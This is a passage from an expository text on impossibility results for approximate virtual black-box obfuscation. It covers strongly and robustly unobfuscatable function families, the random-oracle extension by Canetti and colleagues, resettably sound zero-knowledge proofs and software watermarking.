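- **Randomization by the caller.** For every key L and every x, the map from r to φ<sub>L</sub>(x, r) is a permutation of the n-bit strings. In other words, each possible output comes from exactly one r.

Pseudorandomness hides the value a from anyone who can only query H. The trick with the constant-0 truth table works only if D reuses the string s, and the caller can only guess which r would make φ<sub>L</sub>(x, r) equal to s. More generally, D's answers look as though D had generated its own random bits, so the earlier proof that queries to D reveal nothing still works.

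The permutation condition is needed when the attacker has the obfuscated code. It makes φ<sub>L</sub>(x, r) exactly uniform for every x when the attacker picks r at random. An ordinary pseudorandom function doesn't guarantee this, because it only has to look random to people without the key, and the obfuscator has the key. There could be a rare x for which the function returns the same string for every r, and no one without the key would find it. A designer could choose C′ so that it leads the attack to this x, predict the resulting ciphertext, and plant an error at the query that contains it.

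Barak and colleagues build φ from two more familiar ingredients. One is an ordinary pseudorandom function g<sub>L</sub>. The other is a family of *pseudorandom permutations* σ<sub>S</sub>, which are keyed permutations of the n-bit strings that look random to anyone without the key S. The construction is

$$\varphi_L(x,r)=\sigma_{g_L(x)}(r).$$

g<sub>L</sub> turns x into a key, which selects the permutation that scrambles r. Luby and Rackoff had shown in 1988 how to build pseudorandom permutations from pseudorandom functions, so the construction still requires only one-way functions.

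The permutation condition holds by design. To prove pseudorandomness, Barak and colleagues replace the ingredients one at a time. They first replace g<sub>L</sub> with a truly random function, so that each x gets a random key, and then replace the permutations with truly random functions. Anyone who noticed either change could break the corresponding ingredient. After both changes, each x has its own random function, unless two values of x receive the same key, which is extremely unlikely. Having a separate random function for each x is the same as having one random function of x and r together.

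A permutation can pass for a random function when the outputs are long. A permutation never gives two inputs the same output, while a random function sometimes does, but such repeats are very rare with long outputs. For a random function with 128-bit outputs, the probability of a repeat within a million queries is about 1.5 in 10<sup>27</sup>.

### Theorem 4.3

With D redesigned, the attack on an obfuscated H follows the same steps as in the exact proof, except that it adds a new random r to each gate query. The attack is therefore now randomized instead of deterministic.

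The encrypted bits of a that D′ outputs at the start do not depend on any r, so they aren't freshly random. The attacker can fix this by passing each one through a gate that copies its bit, with a random r, before using it. These copying queries don't depend on the gates in C′. The attacker can also make a fresh copy wherever the circuit uses the same wire twice in one query.

The total probability of failure is at most the sum of the following bounds. Each request for an encrypted bit of a is a fixed input, so it fails with probability at most ε. Each gate query fails with probability at most 64ε, assuming that all earlier answers were correct. The test query contains random encryptions of the bits of b, which are the same for every C′, so it fails with probability at most ε. C′ and T′ are each wrong on the input a with probability at most ε.

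Barak and colleagues call a family of circuits *strongly unobfuscatable* if it has the efficiency and unlearnability of an unobfuscatable circuit ensemble and one can also reconstruct its circuits from approximate implementations. More precisely, there must be an efficient randomised algorithm A and a polynomial p such that, for every circuit H in the family and every ε-approximate implementation H′ of it,

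$$\Pr[A(H')=H]\ge 1-\varepsilon\cdot p(k).$$

Theorem 4.3 states that such a family exists if one-way functions do. The algorithm recovers H itself, so an attacker who starts with a slightly faulty obfuscated program ends up with the original source code, which is correct even on the inputs where the obfuscated program is wrong. The attacker also learns c, which looks random to anyone who can only make queries, so the obfuscator does not provide VBB security.

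Barak and colleagues could rule out exact obfuscators that run in polynomial time without assuming that one-way functions exist. Their argument relied on the obfuscated circuit determining t, the bit that the original circuit outputs on its secret input. An approximate obfuscation need not determine t. If t is 0, an approximate obfuscator can treat the circuit as if it output 1 at some random k-bit input, and the probability of error on each input is only 2<sup>−k</sup>. For a random secret input, the results for t = 0 and t = 1 then have the same distribution, so the argument fails. Theorem 4.3 keeps the assumption for both efficient and inefficient obfuscators.

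### How small the error has to be

The bound 1 − ε·p(k) is useful only when the error is very small compared with the number of queries. Suppose C′ has 1,000 gates, the attack makes one query for each, and the per-input error is one in a million. The probability that any gate query fails is then at most

$$1{,}000\times 64\times 0.000001=0.064,$$

or 6.4%. With 128-bit secrets, the rest of the attack, including the copying of the bits of a, adds only about 0.03 percentage points. The attacker recovers the entire source code at least 93% of the time.

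The table gives the same upper bound on failures in gate queries for other circuit sizes and error rates. A dash means the bound is above 100% and so provides no information.

| Gates in C′ | Error of one in a billion | Error of one in a million | Error of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0064% | 6.4% | – |
| 10,000 | 0.064% | 64% | – |
| 1,000,000 | 6.4% | – | – |

At an error of 1%, the formula's upper bound on the probability of failure for 1,000 gates is 1,000 × 64 × 0.01 = 640, or 64,000%. A bound of 100% or more is useless, and two gates already give 128%. At an error of one in a million, the bound reaches 100% at 15,625 gates. That is not a large circuit, and an obfuscator may make circuits considerably larger.

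A 1% error may still not protect a program. The calculation assumes that every error is in the worst possible place and that the failure probabilities add up without overlap, so the attack could do much better than the bound suggests, though the proof doesn't guarantee this.

For a fixed error rate ε, the bound becomes useless once the secrets are long enough, because p(k) grows with their length. If ε is negligible, ε·p(k) is also negligible and the attack almost always succeeds. Theorem 4.3 therefore rules out obfuscators whose per-input error is negligible or shrinks like the inverse of a sufficiently large polynomial. The argument relies on polynomial slowdown, which keeps C′ small enough for the number of gate queries to stay polynomial.

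### Signing and encrypting with faulty programs

Barak and colleagues state that their results on signature and encryption schemes also extend to approximate obfuscators. For signatures, this follows from Theorem 4.3 with little extra work. If someone publishes a program for their contrived signing algorithm S′ with per-input error ε, the middle part of its output is an ε-approximate implementation of H, from which the attacker recovers H with probability at least 1 − ε·p(k). The attacker also reads the masked key from the program's signature on any message chosen in advance, and this signature is correct with probability at least 1 − ε. Both steps succeed, and give the attacker the signing key, with probability at least 1 − ε·(p(k) + 1). The attacker can then sign every message correctly, including those on which the published program fails.

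The same approach works for message authentication codes, in which the sender and receiver share a secret key and use it to tag and check messages.

For randomised encryption, the exact result requires the obfuscated program to produce ciphertexts with the right distribution. Barak and colleagues note that the result still holds if the distribution is only close to the right one. It holds even if the two distributions are far apart, provided that no efficient test given the message and the key can tell the ciphertexts apart.

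Small per-input errors can also be deliberate. A software vendor might want to *watermark* each copy of a program by embedding a mark that identifies the buyer and is hard to remove without damaging the program. Barak and colleagues suggest that the vendor could change the program's output on one random input and then obfuscate the program to hide the change. For n-bit inputs, the per-input error is only 2<sup>−n</sup>, so customers would almost certainly never notice. But Theorem 4.3 implies that this method can't protect every program. If the vendor marks a circuit from the strongly unobfuscatable family this way, a buyer can almost always recover the original, unmarked circuit.

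### The open question about average error

The proof depends on C′ and T′ being correct at one particular input, a. Because a is part of the original program, it is fixed before the obfuscator tosses any coins, so the per-input error bound guarantees correctness there in nearly every run. Even if the obfuscator can read a from the code it receives, its probability of error at a is still at most ε.

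Low average error provides no such guarantee. An obfuscator can replace C and T with programs that output only zeros, and leave D unchanged. The result disagrees with H only where C or T receives the input a. With 128-bit secrets, these inputs make up at most about 3 in 10<sup>39</sup> of the total, so the average error on uniformly random inputs is negligible. But when the attacker runs the new C′ on the encrypted bits of a, the output is an encryption of zeros, and the test does not return a.

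The obfuscator has removed T, the only component that contained c, so no algorithm can reconstruct H from this code except by guessing c. The circuit family behind Theorem 4.3 is therefore not strongly unobfuscatable if we measure average error instead of per-input error.

This defeats the proof but doesn't provide an obfuscator. All of D's code is still there, including a, b and the cryptographic keys, none of which someone with oracle access could find. An actual obfuscator would have to hide those as well and work for every program, including ones whose secrets don't depend on a single input.

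Barak and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether obfuscators with small average error exist. Ruling them out would require functions with no equivalent of the input a, so that an obfuscator could not remove the secret by erring on only a few inputs. The question was still open when their journal version came out in 2012, and Bitansky and Paneth answered it the following year by constructing such functions.

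## 2013: functions that leak from a program right on just over half its inputs

If a program agrees with one of Bitansky and Paneth's functions on slightly more than half of its inputs, anyone who has the program can recover the function's secret key. An obfuscator therefore can't protect the key by adding errors, wherever it puts them, unless the program is wrong on about half of its inputs.

### Robust unobfuscatable functions

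Let F<sub>k</sub> be a family of functions, one for each key k. Canetti and colleagues, who restate the 2013 result, describe a *robust unobfuscatable* family as one with two properties:

- **Hidden from queries.** If k is random, no efficient algorithm that has only oracle access to F<sub>k</sub> can recover k, except with negligible probability.
- **Recoverable from approximate programs.** An efficient algorithm can recover all of k from any program P that satisfies

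$$\Pr_{x}[P(x)=F_k(x)]\ge \tfrac12+\varepsilon,$$

where x is a random input. Here ε can be any *noticeable* function, meaning one that shrinks no faster than 1/q for some polynomial q. Bitansky and Paneth proved that such a family exists if trapdoor permutations do.

The second property doesn't restrict where the errors are. Whoever wrote P may have known k and chosen every error to defeat the recovery algorithm.

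Theorem 4.3 of Barak and colleagues gives no guarantee at an error of 1% if the attack has to process two or more gates. The 2013 theorem applies at errors of up to 49%, for circuits of any polynomial size. This includes errors of up to 49% on each input, because a bound on the error at each input also bounds the average error. But the 2013 theorem assumes that trapdoor permutations exist, a stronger assumption than Theorem 4.3's, which is that one-way functions exist.

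### Why one half is the limit

A yes-or-no program that is right on exactly half of its inputs agrees equally well with the intended function and with the function that always gives the opposite answer, so its behaviour doesn't show which of the two was intended.

For functions with longer outputs, one half is the limit for a different reason. Suppose a program computes F<sub>k</sub> on inputs starting with 0 and F<sub>k′</sub> on inputs starting with 1, where k and k′ are two keys. The program agrees with each function on at least half of the inputs, so no algorithm can tell which key to recover. A program could agree with each function on 51% of inputs only if the two functions gave the same output on at least 2% of inputs. If different keys almost never give the same output, no such program exists.

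The functions in a robust family can't have one-bit outputs, because yes-or-no functions agree too often. Among any three, at least two agree on each input, so some pair must agree on at least a third of all inputs. A program can match both functions where they agree, and match each one on half of the remaining inputs. It then agrees with both on at least two thirds of inputs, and an algorithm would have to recover two different keys from the same code.

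### An obfuscator with 40% average error

Suppose an obfuscator for a robust family has an average error of 40%. Some runs may produce much worse programs than others, and the recovery algorithm works only on programs that are right on more than half of their inputs.

Because the average error is at most 40%, at most eight runs in nine (0.40/0.45) can produce a program with an error of 45% or more. The other runs, at least one in nine, produce a program that agrees with the original on more than 55% of inputs, and anyone who has such a program can recover the whole key. A simulator with oracle access has only a negligible chance of recovering it.

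The same calculation works when the average error is closer to one half. If it is 49%, at least one run in a hundred produces a program that is right on more than 50.5% of inputs. Canetti and colleagues give a slightly looser general bound. If the average error is 1/2 − ε, at least a fraction ε/2 of runs produce a program that agrees with the original on at least (1 + ε)/2 of inputs. For a 40% error, this guarantees 55% agreement in only one run in twenty, which is still far more than VBB security allows.

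The 2013 paper concludes that if trapdoor permutations exist, some family of functions has no approximate obfuscator with average error 1/2 − ε, for any noticeable ε. In *On the Impossibility of Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation in Idealized Models*, Mahmoody, Mohammed and Nematihaji describe this result as ruling out approximate VBB obfuscation for general circuits under the same assumption.

### Spreading the secret over every input

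A robust function can't rely on a single input like a, so it has to leak its secret through ordinary inputs. The attacker's queries also have to look like random inputs, or an obfuscator could make the program err on just those queries. Even then, some answers will be wrong, and the attacker needs a way to handle them.

In *Public-Key Watermarking Schemes for Pseudorandom Functions*, Yang, Yu and colleagues describe the 2013 functions as *random-self-reducible* versions of the 2001 ones. A problem is random-self-reducible if one can solve any instance by solving other instances that look random. The paper's own robust functions use the same idea, and one version is simple enough to explain in full.

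The function contains three random-looking secrets, α, β and s, where s is the secret that the attacker wants. It also contains the keys of a fully homomorphic encryption scheme and a pseudorandom function G. Each input consists of a selector, a string x and a ciphertext c:

| Selector | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | an encryption of α |
| 1 | G(x, c) |
| 2 | G(x ⊕ α, c) ⊕ β |
| 3 | G(x ⊕ m ⊕ β, c) ⊕ s, where m is the string encrypted in c |

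In the 2001 construction, C returned b only on input a. Here, someone who knew α could similarly recover β from selectors 1 and 2, but using any x. They would query selector 1 at x and selector 2 at x ⊕ α, then XOR the answers. Both answers contain G(x, c), which cancels out and leaves β.

The attacker doesn't know α, but can get by with an encryption of it:

1. Query selector 0 on a random x and c to get an encryption of α.
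2. Query selector 1 on a new random x and c. Then run the obfuscated program homomorphically, with selector 2, on x ⊕ α. XORing the two answers under encryption gives an encryption of β.
3. Pick a random string γ and turn the encryption of β into an encryption of β ⊕ γ. Submit this ciphertext to selector 3 with a new random x. The answer is G(x ⊕ γ, c) ⊕ s.
4. Query selector 1 at x ⊕ γ with the same ciphertext. The answer is G(x ⊕ γ, c), and XORing it with the previous answer gives s.

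A toy example with four-bit strings shows the cancellations. Let α be 1010, β be 0101 and s be 1001. The values of G are made up, and the table leaves out the encryption.

| Query | Value of G in the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Selector 1 at x = 0110 | 0011 | 0011 |
| Selector 2 at x ⊕ α = 1100 | 0011 | 0011 ⊕ β = 0110 |
| Selector 3 at x = 1110, with β ⊕ γ = 0110 encrypted | 0111 | 0111 ⊕ s = 1110 |
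| Selector 1 at x ⊕ γ = 1101 | 0111 | 0111 |

The first two answers XOR to 0101, which is β. The last two XOR to 1001, which is s. In the second pair, γ is 0011.

None of this helps someone who can only query the function. Every answer from selectors 1 to 3 includes a value of G, which looks like a fresh random string unless two queries lead to the same input of G. To make that happen, one has to know α or β, or have an encryption of β. The encrypted α from selector 0 doesn't help, because turning it into an encryption of β requires running the program's code under encryption, and someone with oracle access doesn't have the code. Until two queries lead to the same input of G, the answers look random and don't help in choosing the next query, so each attempt to find such a pair is a blind guess.

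### Queries that a faulty program can't single out

The obfuscator that replaced C and T with zeros would no longer work on this function. The attack can use any x, so the program would have to be wrong on a large share of all inputs to stop it.

The random string γ is there for the same reason. Without it, the attacker would submit an encryption of β. The program contains the decryption key, so an obfuscator could add a check that decrypts each ciphertext and returns a wrong answer whenever the content is β. If β has 128 bits, only about one string in 2<sup>128</sup> has β as its content, so the check would have almost no effect on the average error. Adding γ prevents this by making the content a random string.

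Even a ciphertext with random content might reveal the attack, because genuine ciphertexts can differ from random strings in ways that someone with the decryption key can detect. This is a problem in the lattice-based encryption scheme that Yang and colleagues use, where decryption first produces a number between 0 and some large modulus q. The number is close to 0 for an encrypted 0 and close to q/2 for an encrypted 1, but for a random string it could be anywhere in the range. An obfuscator could make the program fail whenever the number is very close to 0 or q/2, which would stop the attack and affect very few random inputs.

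Yang and colleagues solve this by adding a random number between 0 and about q/2 to the relevant part of the ciphertext before the attacker submits it. If the modulus q is around 1,000, an encrypted 0 then gives a number between 0 and about 500, and an encrypted 1 gives one between about 500 and 1,000. The bit can still be read by checking which half of the range the number falls in. But if the bit is random, the number is spread over the whole range, just as it is for a random string.

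The program's errors can also depend on the ciphertext it should return. For example, it could return a wrong answer whenever the correct ciphertext starts with 000, which would slightly skew everything the attacker builds from its ciphertexts. Each ciphertext therefore comes with several encryptions of zero. The attacker adds a random selection of them to it, which restores the randomness without changing the content.

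These arguments hold even if the adversary has the function's complete key. Under Yang and colleagues' definition of robustness, the adversary can take any polynomial amount of time to write a program, which may be wrong on a limited share of inputs. The attack must recover the secret from that program except with negligible probability.

### Outvoting wrong answers

Because the attacker's queries look random, the program can't be wrong on all of them without also being wrong on many other inputs. A program that is wrong on, say, 5% of inputs will still answer some queries incorrectly, so the attacker repeats each step and uses the most common answer.

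The attacker can't vote on supposed encryptions of β, because two encryptions of the same string look unrelated, so the vote has to wait until there are values for s. The attacker collects N encryptions of α, derives N supposed encryptions of β from each one, and uses each of those to compute N values for s. With N = 100, that makes a million values. The attacker then finds the most common value for each encryption of β, the most common of those results for each encryption of α, and finally the most common result overall.

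This works if the average error is below 1/8. Both β and s come from pairs of answers, and a pair is useful only if both answers are right. Selector 2 accounts for a quarter of all inputs, so a program that is wrong on half of those inputs has an average error of only 1/8. But it spoils half of the pairs that give β, which makes the vote unreliable.

Yang and colleagues raise the limit to almost 1/6 by including an encryption of α in every answer. This makes selector 0 unnecessary, so each of the three remaining selectors covers a third of the inputs. Getting half of one selector's answers wrong now requires an average error of 1/6.

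Another version needs only one-way functions. It uses ordinary encryption, and the attacker processes a circuit gate by gate, as in the 2001 construction. But voting doesn't work here. The attacker can't see which answer to a gate query is right, so it would have to feed each one into the next gate separately, and the number of possibilities would multiply at every gate. With three answers per gate, a circuit of only 100 gates would lead to 3<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>.

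Without voting, the error has to be tiny. The selector in this version has eight possible values, one of which is for gates. A gate query also contains two encrypted bits, which have four possible combinations. Gate queries with one particular pair of bits therefore make up 1/32 of all inputs. A program that got only these wrong would have an average error of about 3%, but it would almost certainly ruin any computation with many gates.

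More generally, each gate query fails with probability at most 32 times the average error. As with Theorem 4.3, the bound gets worse as the circuit grows. Yang and colleagues claim robustness for this version only when the average error is negligible.

### When the program may decline to answer

Gates cause trouble only because the program can give wrong answers. Suppose instead that it may output ⊥, but every answer it does give is correct. If a gate query returns ⊥, the attacker encrypts the same two bits again with fresh randomness and retries. The first answer must be right, so the attacker moves on to the next gate with just one ciphertext.

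If the program answers a random 2% of queries, each gate takes 50 attempts on average, and a circuit of 1,000 gates takes about 50,000, which is far more than 1,000 but far fewer than 3<sup>100</sup>. The function must still prevent the program from recognising gate queries and leaving them all unanswered.

This helps explain why Bitansky and Paneth need only one-way functions to rule out obfuscators whose programs output ⊥ with probability close to 1. Their result is separate from the theorem about average error. Replacing each ⊥ with a guess doesn't make that theorem apply, because robust functions have long outputs, and a guess at a 128-bit output is almost always wrong. A program that answers 2% of inputs would still agree with the function on only about 2% of them, far below the one half that the theorem requires.

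### Checking answers instead of counting them

Yang and colleagues' voting method tolerates an error of almost 1/6, while Bitansky and Paneth's 2013 functions tolerate almost 1/2. One important difference is that the recovery algorithm for the 2013 functions uses a *verification key*, which every output includes. Yang and colleagues don't describe how the algorithm uses this key.

First, the attacker can identify the function by running the program on many random inputs and noting which verification key appears most often. If the program is right on 51% of inputs, at least 51% of its outputs contain the real key. All other keys together appear in at most 49%, so with enough samples the real key appears most often. At exactly 50%, the program could include a different function's key in the other half of its outputs, and the attacker could no longer tell which key was real. The same limit applies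 to any robust family.

Once the attacker has the right key, the attacker could use it to check individual answers and discard every answer that fails. Wrong answers would then become missing ones, and the attacker could retry, as with a program that outputs ⊥. The attacker would no longer need most of the answers in each step to be right.

A wrong answer must fail the check even if the person who wrote the program has all of the function's secrets. An ordinary digital signature on each answer would not meet this requirement, because the obfuscator receives the original program's source code, which would have to contain the signing key, and so could produce a program that signs wrong answers too. A proof that the answer is correct would meet it, as long as the proof doesn't reveal the secret to people who can only query the function. The need for such a check may be why the theorem about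 average error assumes trapdoor permutations, while the one about missing answers does not.

The verification key prevents the 2013 functions from being pseudorandom, even though their secret stays hidden. Anyone who queries such a function twice will see the same key in both outputs, which would almost never happen with a random function. Yang and colleagues needed functions that were both robust and pseudorandom, so they dropped the verification key and accepted a lower tolerance for errors.

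## 2013 to 2016: what those functions were used to prove

The 2013 theorem is also useful for proving that exact obfuscators can't exist. A researcher attempting such a proof may only be able to turn the exact obfuscator into an approximate one, and then the 2001 theorem doesn't help. Canetti and colleagues faced this problem in 2015, when they asked whether VBB obfuscation becomes possible if everyone shares a random function.

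### Obfuscating with a random oracle

A *random oracle* is a function chosen completely at random that everyone can query. It always gives the same answer to the same string, and its answer to a new string is unrelated to all the others. It is an idealisation because nobody could store such a function. Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure with a random oracle and then replace the oracle with a hash function such as SHA-3. Mahmoody and colleagues point out that people could have used an oracle-based obfuscator in the same way, as a practical heuristic, despite the 2001 theorem.

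There was some reason to hope for one, because the 2001 attack fails if the obfuscated C calls an oracle that D can't call. Barak and colleagues had dealt with this only for original programs that may call the oracle themselves. That left open whether an obfuscator could use the oracle to protect programs that don't call it.

Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai raised that question in 2004, after using a random oracle to obfuscate certain kinds of programs. Ten years later, two groups showed that a different oracle, which does algebra on hidden values, makes VBB obfuscation possible for all circuits. A random oracle has no algebraic structure, but nobody had shown that an obfuscator needs it.

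Canetti and colleagues proved that a random oracle is not enough to make general program obfuscation possible, assuming that trapdoor permutations exist. They showed how to convert any obfuscator that uses a random oracle into one that doesn't, but that has a small average error. The 2013 theorem rules out the converted obfuscator, so the original can't exist either.

### Taking the oracle away

Let B be the program that the oracle-based obfuscator produces from an original program C. B may call the oracle. The converted obfuscator works as follows:

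1. Run the oracle-based obfuscator on C and make up a random answer to each of its oracle queries. Keep these queries and answers on a private list. The result is B.
2. Test B on many random inputs. If B queries a string that is on the private list or that came up in an earlier test, repeat the earlier answer. Otherwise, make up a new one. Copy every query from the tests, along with its answer, into a second list, which we call the record.
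3. Discard the private list. Publish B together with the record and a supply of spare random answers.

To run the published program on an input x, a user runs B on x without an oracle. B receives the recorded answer if it queries a string in the record, and one of the spare answers for any other query.

Publishing the private list instead of the record would make the program exactly correct, but it could reveal the secret. For example, a random oracle R makes it easy to obfuscate a password checker that accepts only a 128-bit string a. The obfuscator queries R on a, gets h, and outputs a program that accepts x if R(x) = h. The program contains h but not a, and the only way to find a is to guess.

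In this example, the private list has a single entry, which pairs a with h. Anyone who saw the list would know the password. The record contains only random test inputs and their answers. Even after 100 million tests, the chance that a is among the inputs is about 3 in 10<sup>31</sup>.

But the converted program rejects every input, including the correct password. When a user enters a, the program doesn't find it in the record, so it uses a spare answer, which almost certainly differs from h.

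Like the always-reject signature verifier, this checker has negligible average error but a per-input error close to 1. Neither the 2001 theorem nor Theorem 4.3 rules out an obfuscator with such errors, so the proof needs a theorem about average error.

### Why the record gives nothing away

An obfuscator that uses a random oracle has to be secure against adversaries who can also query the oracle. Such an adversary has B, so it can run B on random inputs and record the oracle's answers to B's queries. This produces a record just like the published one, so the adversary learns nothing from the published record that it couldn't learn from B and the oracle.

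For any adversary A′ that attacks the converted program, we can build an adversary A that attacks the original obfuscator. A receives B, tests it using the real oracle, assembles the record and the spare answers, and passes everything to A′. This input has exactly the same distribution as a converted program, because answers generated at random as needed have the same distribution as those of a random function. A and A′ therefore output 1 with the same probability.

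If the original obfuscator is secure, some simulator matches A using only queries to C, and the same simulator matches A′. It doesn't need a random oracle, because the definition that Canetti and colleagues use gives the simulator access only to the original function. The converted obfuscator is therefore VBB secure without any oracle.

This argument would not work for the private list. An adversary with B and the oracle can look up the answer to any string, but can't tell which strings the obfuscator asked about. To find them in the password example, the adversary would have to guess a.

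### How many tests are needed

The converted program can go wrong only if B queries a string that is on the private list but not in the record. The obfuscator used the oracle's answer to that string to produce B, and the spare answer is probably different. B doesn't depend on the oracle's answers to other strings missing from the record, so a spare random answer works just as well for those.

Consider one string on the private list, and suppose that on a random input, B queries it at a given point with probability p. It causes an error only if B queries it on the user's input but did not do so in any of T tests. For a random input, the probability of this is at most

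$$p\,(1-p)^{T}.$$

If p is large, the string almost certainly came up in a test and is in the record. If p is tiny, the string is probably missing from the record, but B almost never queries it. The table shows the result for 100 million tests.

| Chance that B queries the string on a random input | Chance that B queries it on the user's input but in no test |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 4.5 in a trillion |
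| 1 in 100 million | 3,700 in a trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 900 in a trillion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion |

The worst case is p = 1/(T + 1), and even then the probability is below 1/T. If B has size |B|, it makes at most |B| queries in a run. If the obfuscator made q queries, the private list contains q strings. Adding up all the combinations gives a total error of at most |B| × q/T. To keep the added error below δ, the obfuscator therefore needs

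$$T=\frac{|B|\times q}{\delta}$$

tests. For a program of size 10,000, an obfuscator that makes 100 oracle queries and an added error of 1%, this is

$$\frac{10{,}000\times 100}{0.01}=100{,}000{,}000.$$

If B made five oracle queries in each test, the record could contain 500 million entries, and the published program would include all of them. That would be absurd in practice, but the proof only requires the size to stay polynomial.

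Halving the added error doubles the number of tests. The error can be as small as the inverse of any polynomial, but it can't be negligible, because that would take more than a polynomial number of tests. An impossibility theorem that covered only negligible average error would therefore not be enough.

The 2013 theorem tolerates the same share of errors in programs of any polynomial size, which also makes it easier to use. Reducing the error requires more tests, which can mean a longer record and a larger program. If the tolerance shrank as programs grew, it could then fall along with the error.

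### What the conversion rules out

The oracle-based obfuscator can be approximate. If its average error is ε, the converted one has an average error of at most ε + δ. With δ = 5%, an oracle-based obfuscator with an average error of 40% would give an ordinary one with an average error of at most 45%, which the 2013 theorem rules out. Canetti and colleagues conclude that some family of functions has no approximate obfuscator with average error noticeably below one half, even if everyone has a random oracle. The result also holds if the oracle is a random permutation that anyone can query in both directions.

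Canetti and colleagues took the outline of their proof from Impagliazzo and Rudich, who in 1989 studied whether two people on a tapped line could use a random oracle to agree on a secret key. Impagliazzo and Rudich also removed the oracle from a supposed solution, then showed that a solution without the oracle was impossible. That last step relied on a simple fact about eavesdroppers with unlimited computing power. For obfuscation, no result that could serve as the last step was available until 2013.

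The conversion fails for oracles whose answers are related, because an answer made up at random could contradict an earlier one. In 2016, Mahmoody and colleagues extended the impossibility result to random trapdoor permutations and to generic groups, where an oracle adds group elements hidden behind random labels. For generic groups, their converted program solves linear equations to check whether the recorded answers determine the new one, and makes up an answer only if they don't.

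### Proofs to a verifier that can be reset

Unobfuscatable functions can also help to build cryptographic protocols. In 2012, Bitansky and Paneth used them to design a new kind of zero-knowledge proof in *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique*.

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a conversation in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It is *sound* if a cheating prover can't convince the verifier of a false statement. To show that the verifier learns nothing else, one describes a simulator that produces a conversation that looks like a real one without being given a proof of the statement. This simulator is more powerful than the one in the VBB definition, because it is allowed to use the verifier's code.

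Some verifiers run on smart cards or virtual machines, which an attacker may be able to reset to an earlier state. After a reset, the verifier makes the same random choices again, and the attacker can send it different messages. A proof is *resettably sound* if a cheating prover can't convince the verifier of a false statement, no matter how many times they reset it.

Resettable soundness seems to conflict with zero knowledge. Early simulators used the verifier only as a black box, running it, rewinding it and trying different messages without looking at its code. A cheating prover who can reset the verifier can do all of this too. If such a simulator could produce a convincing conversation, the cheating prover could run it to convince the real verifier of a false statement. The simulator therefore has to use the verifier's code, which is the only thing it has that the cheating prover doesn't.

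An unobfuscatable function has a secret that one can recover from code but not from queries. In simplified form, the protocol has three steps:

1. The verifier picks a random key k for an unobfuscatable function F<sub>k</sub> and commits to it, which fixes k without revealing it.
2. The two run a protocol that lets the prover learn F<sub>k</sub>(x) for one input x of the prover's choice. The verifier doesn't learn x.
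3. The prover proves that either the statement is true or the prover knows k. The proof doesn't reveal which.

An honest prover does not need k. In the second step they submit an input of all zeros, and in the third they rely on the statement being true.

A cheating prover needs k. By resetting the verifier, they can learn F<sub>k</sub>(x) for as many inputs as they like, but this is only oracle access and doesn't reveal k.

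The simulator has the verifier's code and wraps it in a program that takes any x, plays the prover's part in the second step and outputs F<sub>k</sub>(x). Since this program computes F<sub>k</sub>, the simulator can recover k from it and complete the third step without knowing whether the statement is true.

### Verifiers that refuse to answer

The simulator must work with dishonest verifiers. The full protocol makes the verifier prove at every step that it is following the rules, so it can't give a wrong value of F<sub>k</sub>(x) undetected, but it can stop responding. If it responds only 2% of the time, the simulator can run 500 copies of it with fresh random choices and use the first answer. The probability that none of the copies responds is about 1 in 24,000.

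Repetition doesn't help if the verifier always refuses on a particular input. In the protocol, the prover encrypts x under a key it fixed at the start and sends the ciphertext to the verifier. Bitansky and Paneth give the example of a scheme whose ciphertext is the XOR of x and the key. A verifier could refuse, without knowing the key, whenever the ciphertext is all zeros, which happens exactly when x equals the key.

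The simulator's program contains that key because it has to encrypt x. In the exact proof from 2001, the attack's queries depend on the gates of the program it is given, so they could depend on the key and include the one input on which the verifier always refuses.

Bitansky and Paneth therefore used the strongly unobfuscatable functions of Theorem 4.3, whose secrets can be recovered with queries that hardly depend on the program's gates. For any input fixed before the prover picks an n-bit key, the chance that the key equals that input is only 2<sup>−n</sup>. Theorem 4.3 allows a per-input error this small.

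The 2012 protocol assumes the existence of *oblivious transfer*, a protocol in which one person receives one of another's two messages without revealing which one they chose. Earlier protocols assumed collision-resistant hash functions instead. With the robust functions of 2013, Bitansky and Paneth assumed only one-way functions and used fewer rounds of messages. Their result on programs that may output ⊥ suits this setting because a verifier that has to prove its answers correct can refuse to answer but can't give a wrong answer.

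### From the proofs back to obfuscation

Conversely, given a resettably sound zero-knowledge protocol, Bitansky and Paneth construct a family of functions that no obfuscator can protect. Their construction turns the protocol's verifier into a function.

Let g be a one-way function. The key of the new function consists of a random input w for g, the verifier's random choices r, and a secret bit b. The function handles three kinds of input:

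- On a special input, it returns y = g(w).
- On the prover's messages so far, it returns the verifier's next message in a proof that g maps some input to y. The verifier uses the random choices r.
- On a complete set of prover messages, it returns b if the verifier accepts the proof, and ⊥ otherwise.

Someone who can only query this function is effectively a prover who can reset the verifier, and they can learn b only by completing a convincing proof. Soundness alone doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out proofs of false statements and this statement is true. The construction therefore starts from a protocol with a stronger guarantee, that an input g maps to y can be extracted from any prover who succeeds. A method for learning b from queries would then give a way to invert g.

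Someone with code for the function has code for the verifier. They can run the zero-knowledge simulator on the verifier's code to get a conversation that the verifier accepts, then feed the prover's messages into the function to learn b.

Bitansky and Paneth (2015) state in *On Non-Black-Box Simulation and the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation* that this works for any resettably sound zero-knowledge protocol. If VBB obfuscation of all programs were possible, no such protocol could exist. The functions this construction produces are not necessarily robust, because the secret can be recovered from an exact program but a few errors might hide it.

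### Watermarks on approximate copies

A third use of these functions concerns software watermarking. A watermarking scheme has one algorithm that embeds a mark in a program and another that extracts it. Extraction should still work on any program that an attacker makes from the marked copy, as long as that program does almost the same job.

In *Equipping Public-Key Cryptographic Primitives with Watermarking*, Nishimaki describes an application to car keys. The car and the owner's phone contain the same pseudorandom function, and the car unlocks if the phone answers a random challenge correctly. If the phone's copy of the function carries a mark identifying the owner, the mark remains readable in any copy of the software that still opens the car.

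Barak and colleagues proved that if *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists, no secure watermarking scheme can leave a program's function completely unchanged. This kind of obfuscation hides which of two equal-sized programs was obfuscated, provided that both compute the same function. If the marked and unmarked programs compute the same function, an attacker can obfuscate the marked one, and no extraction algorithm can then tell whether it had a mark.

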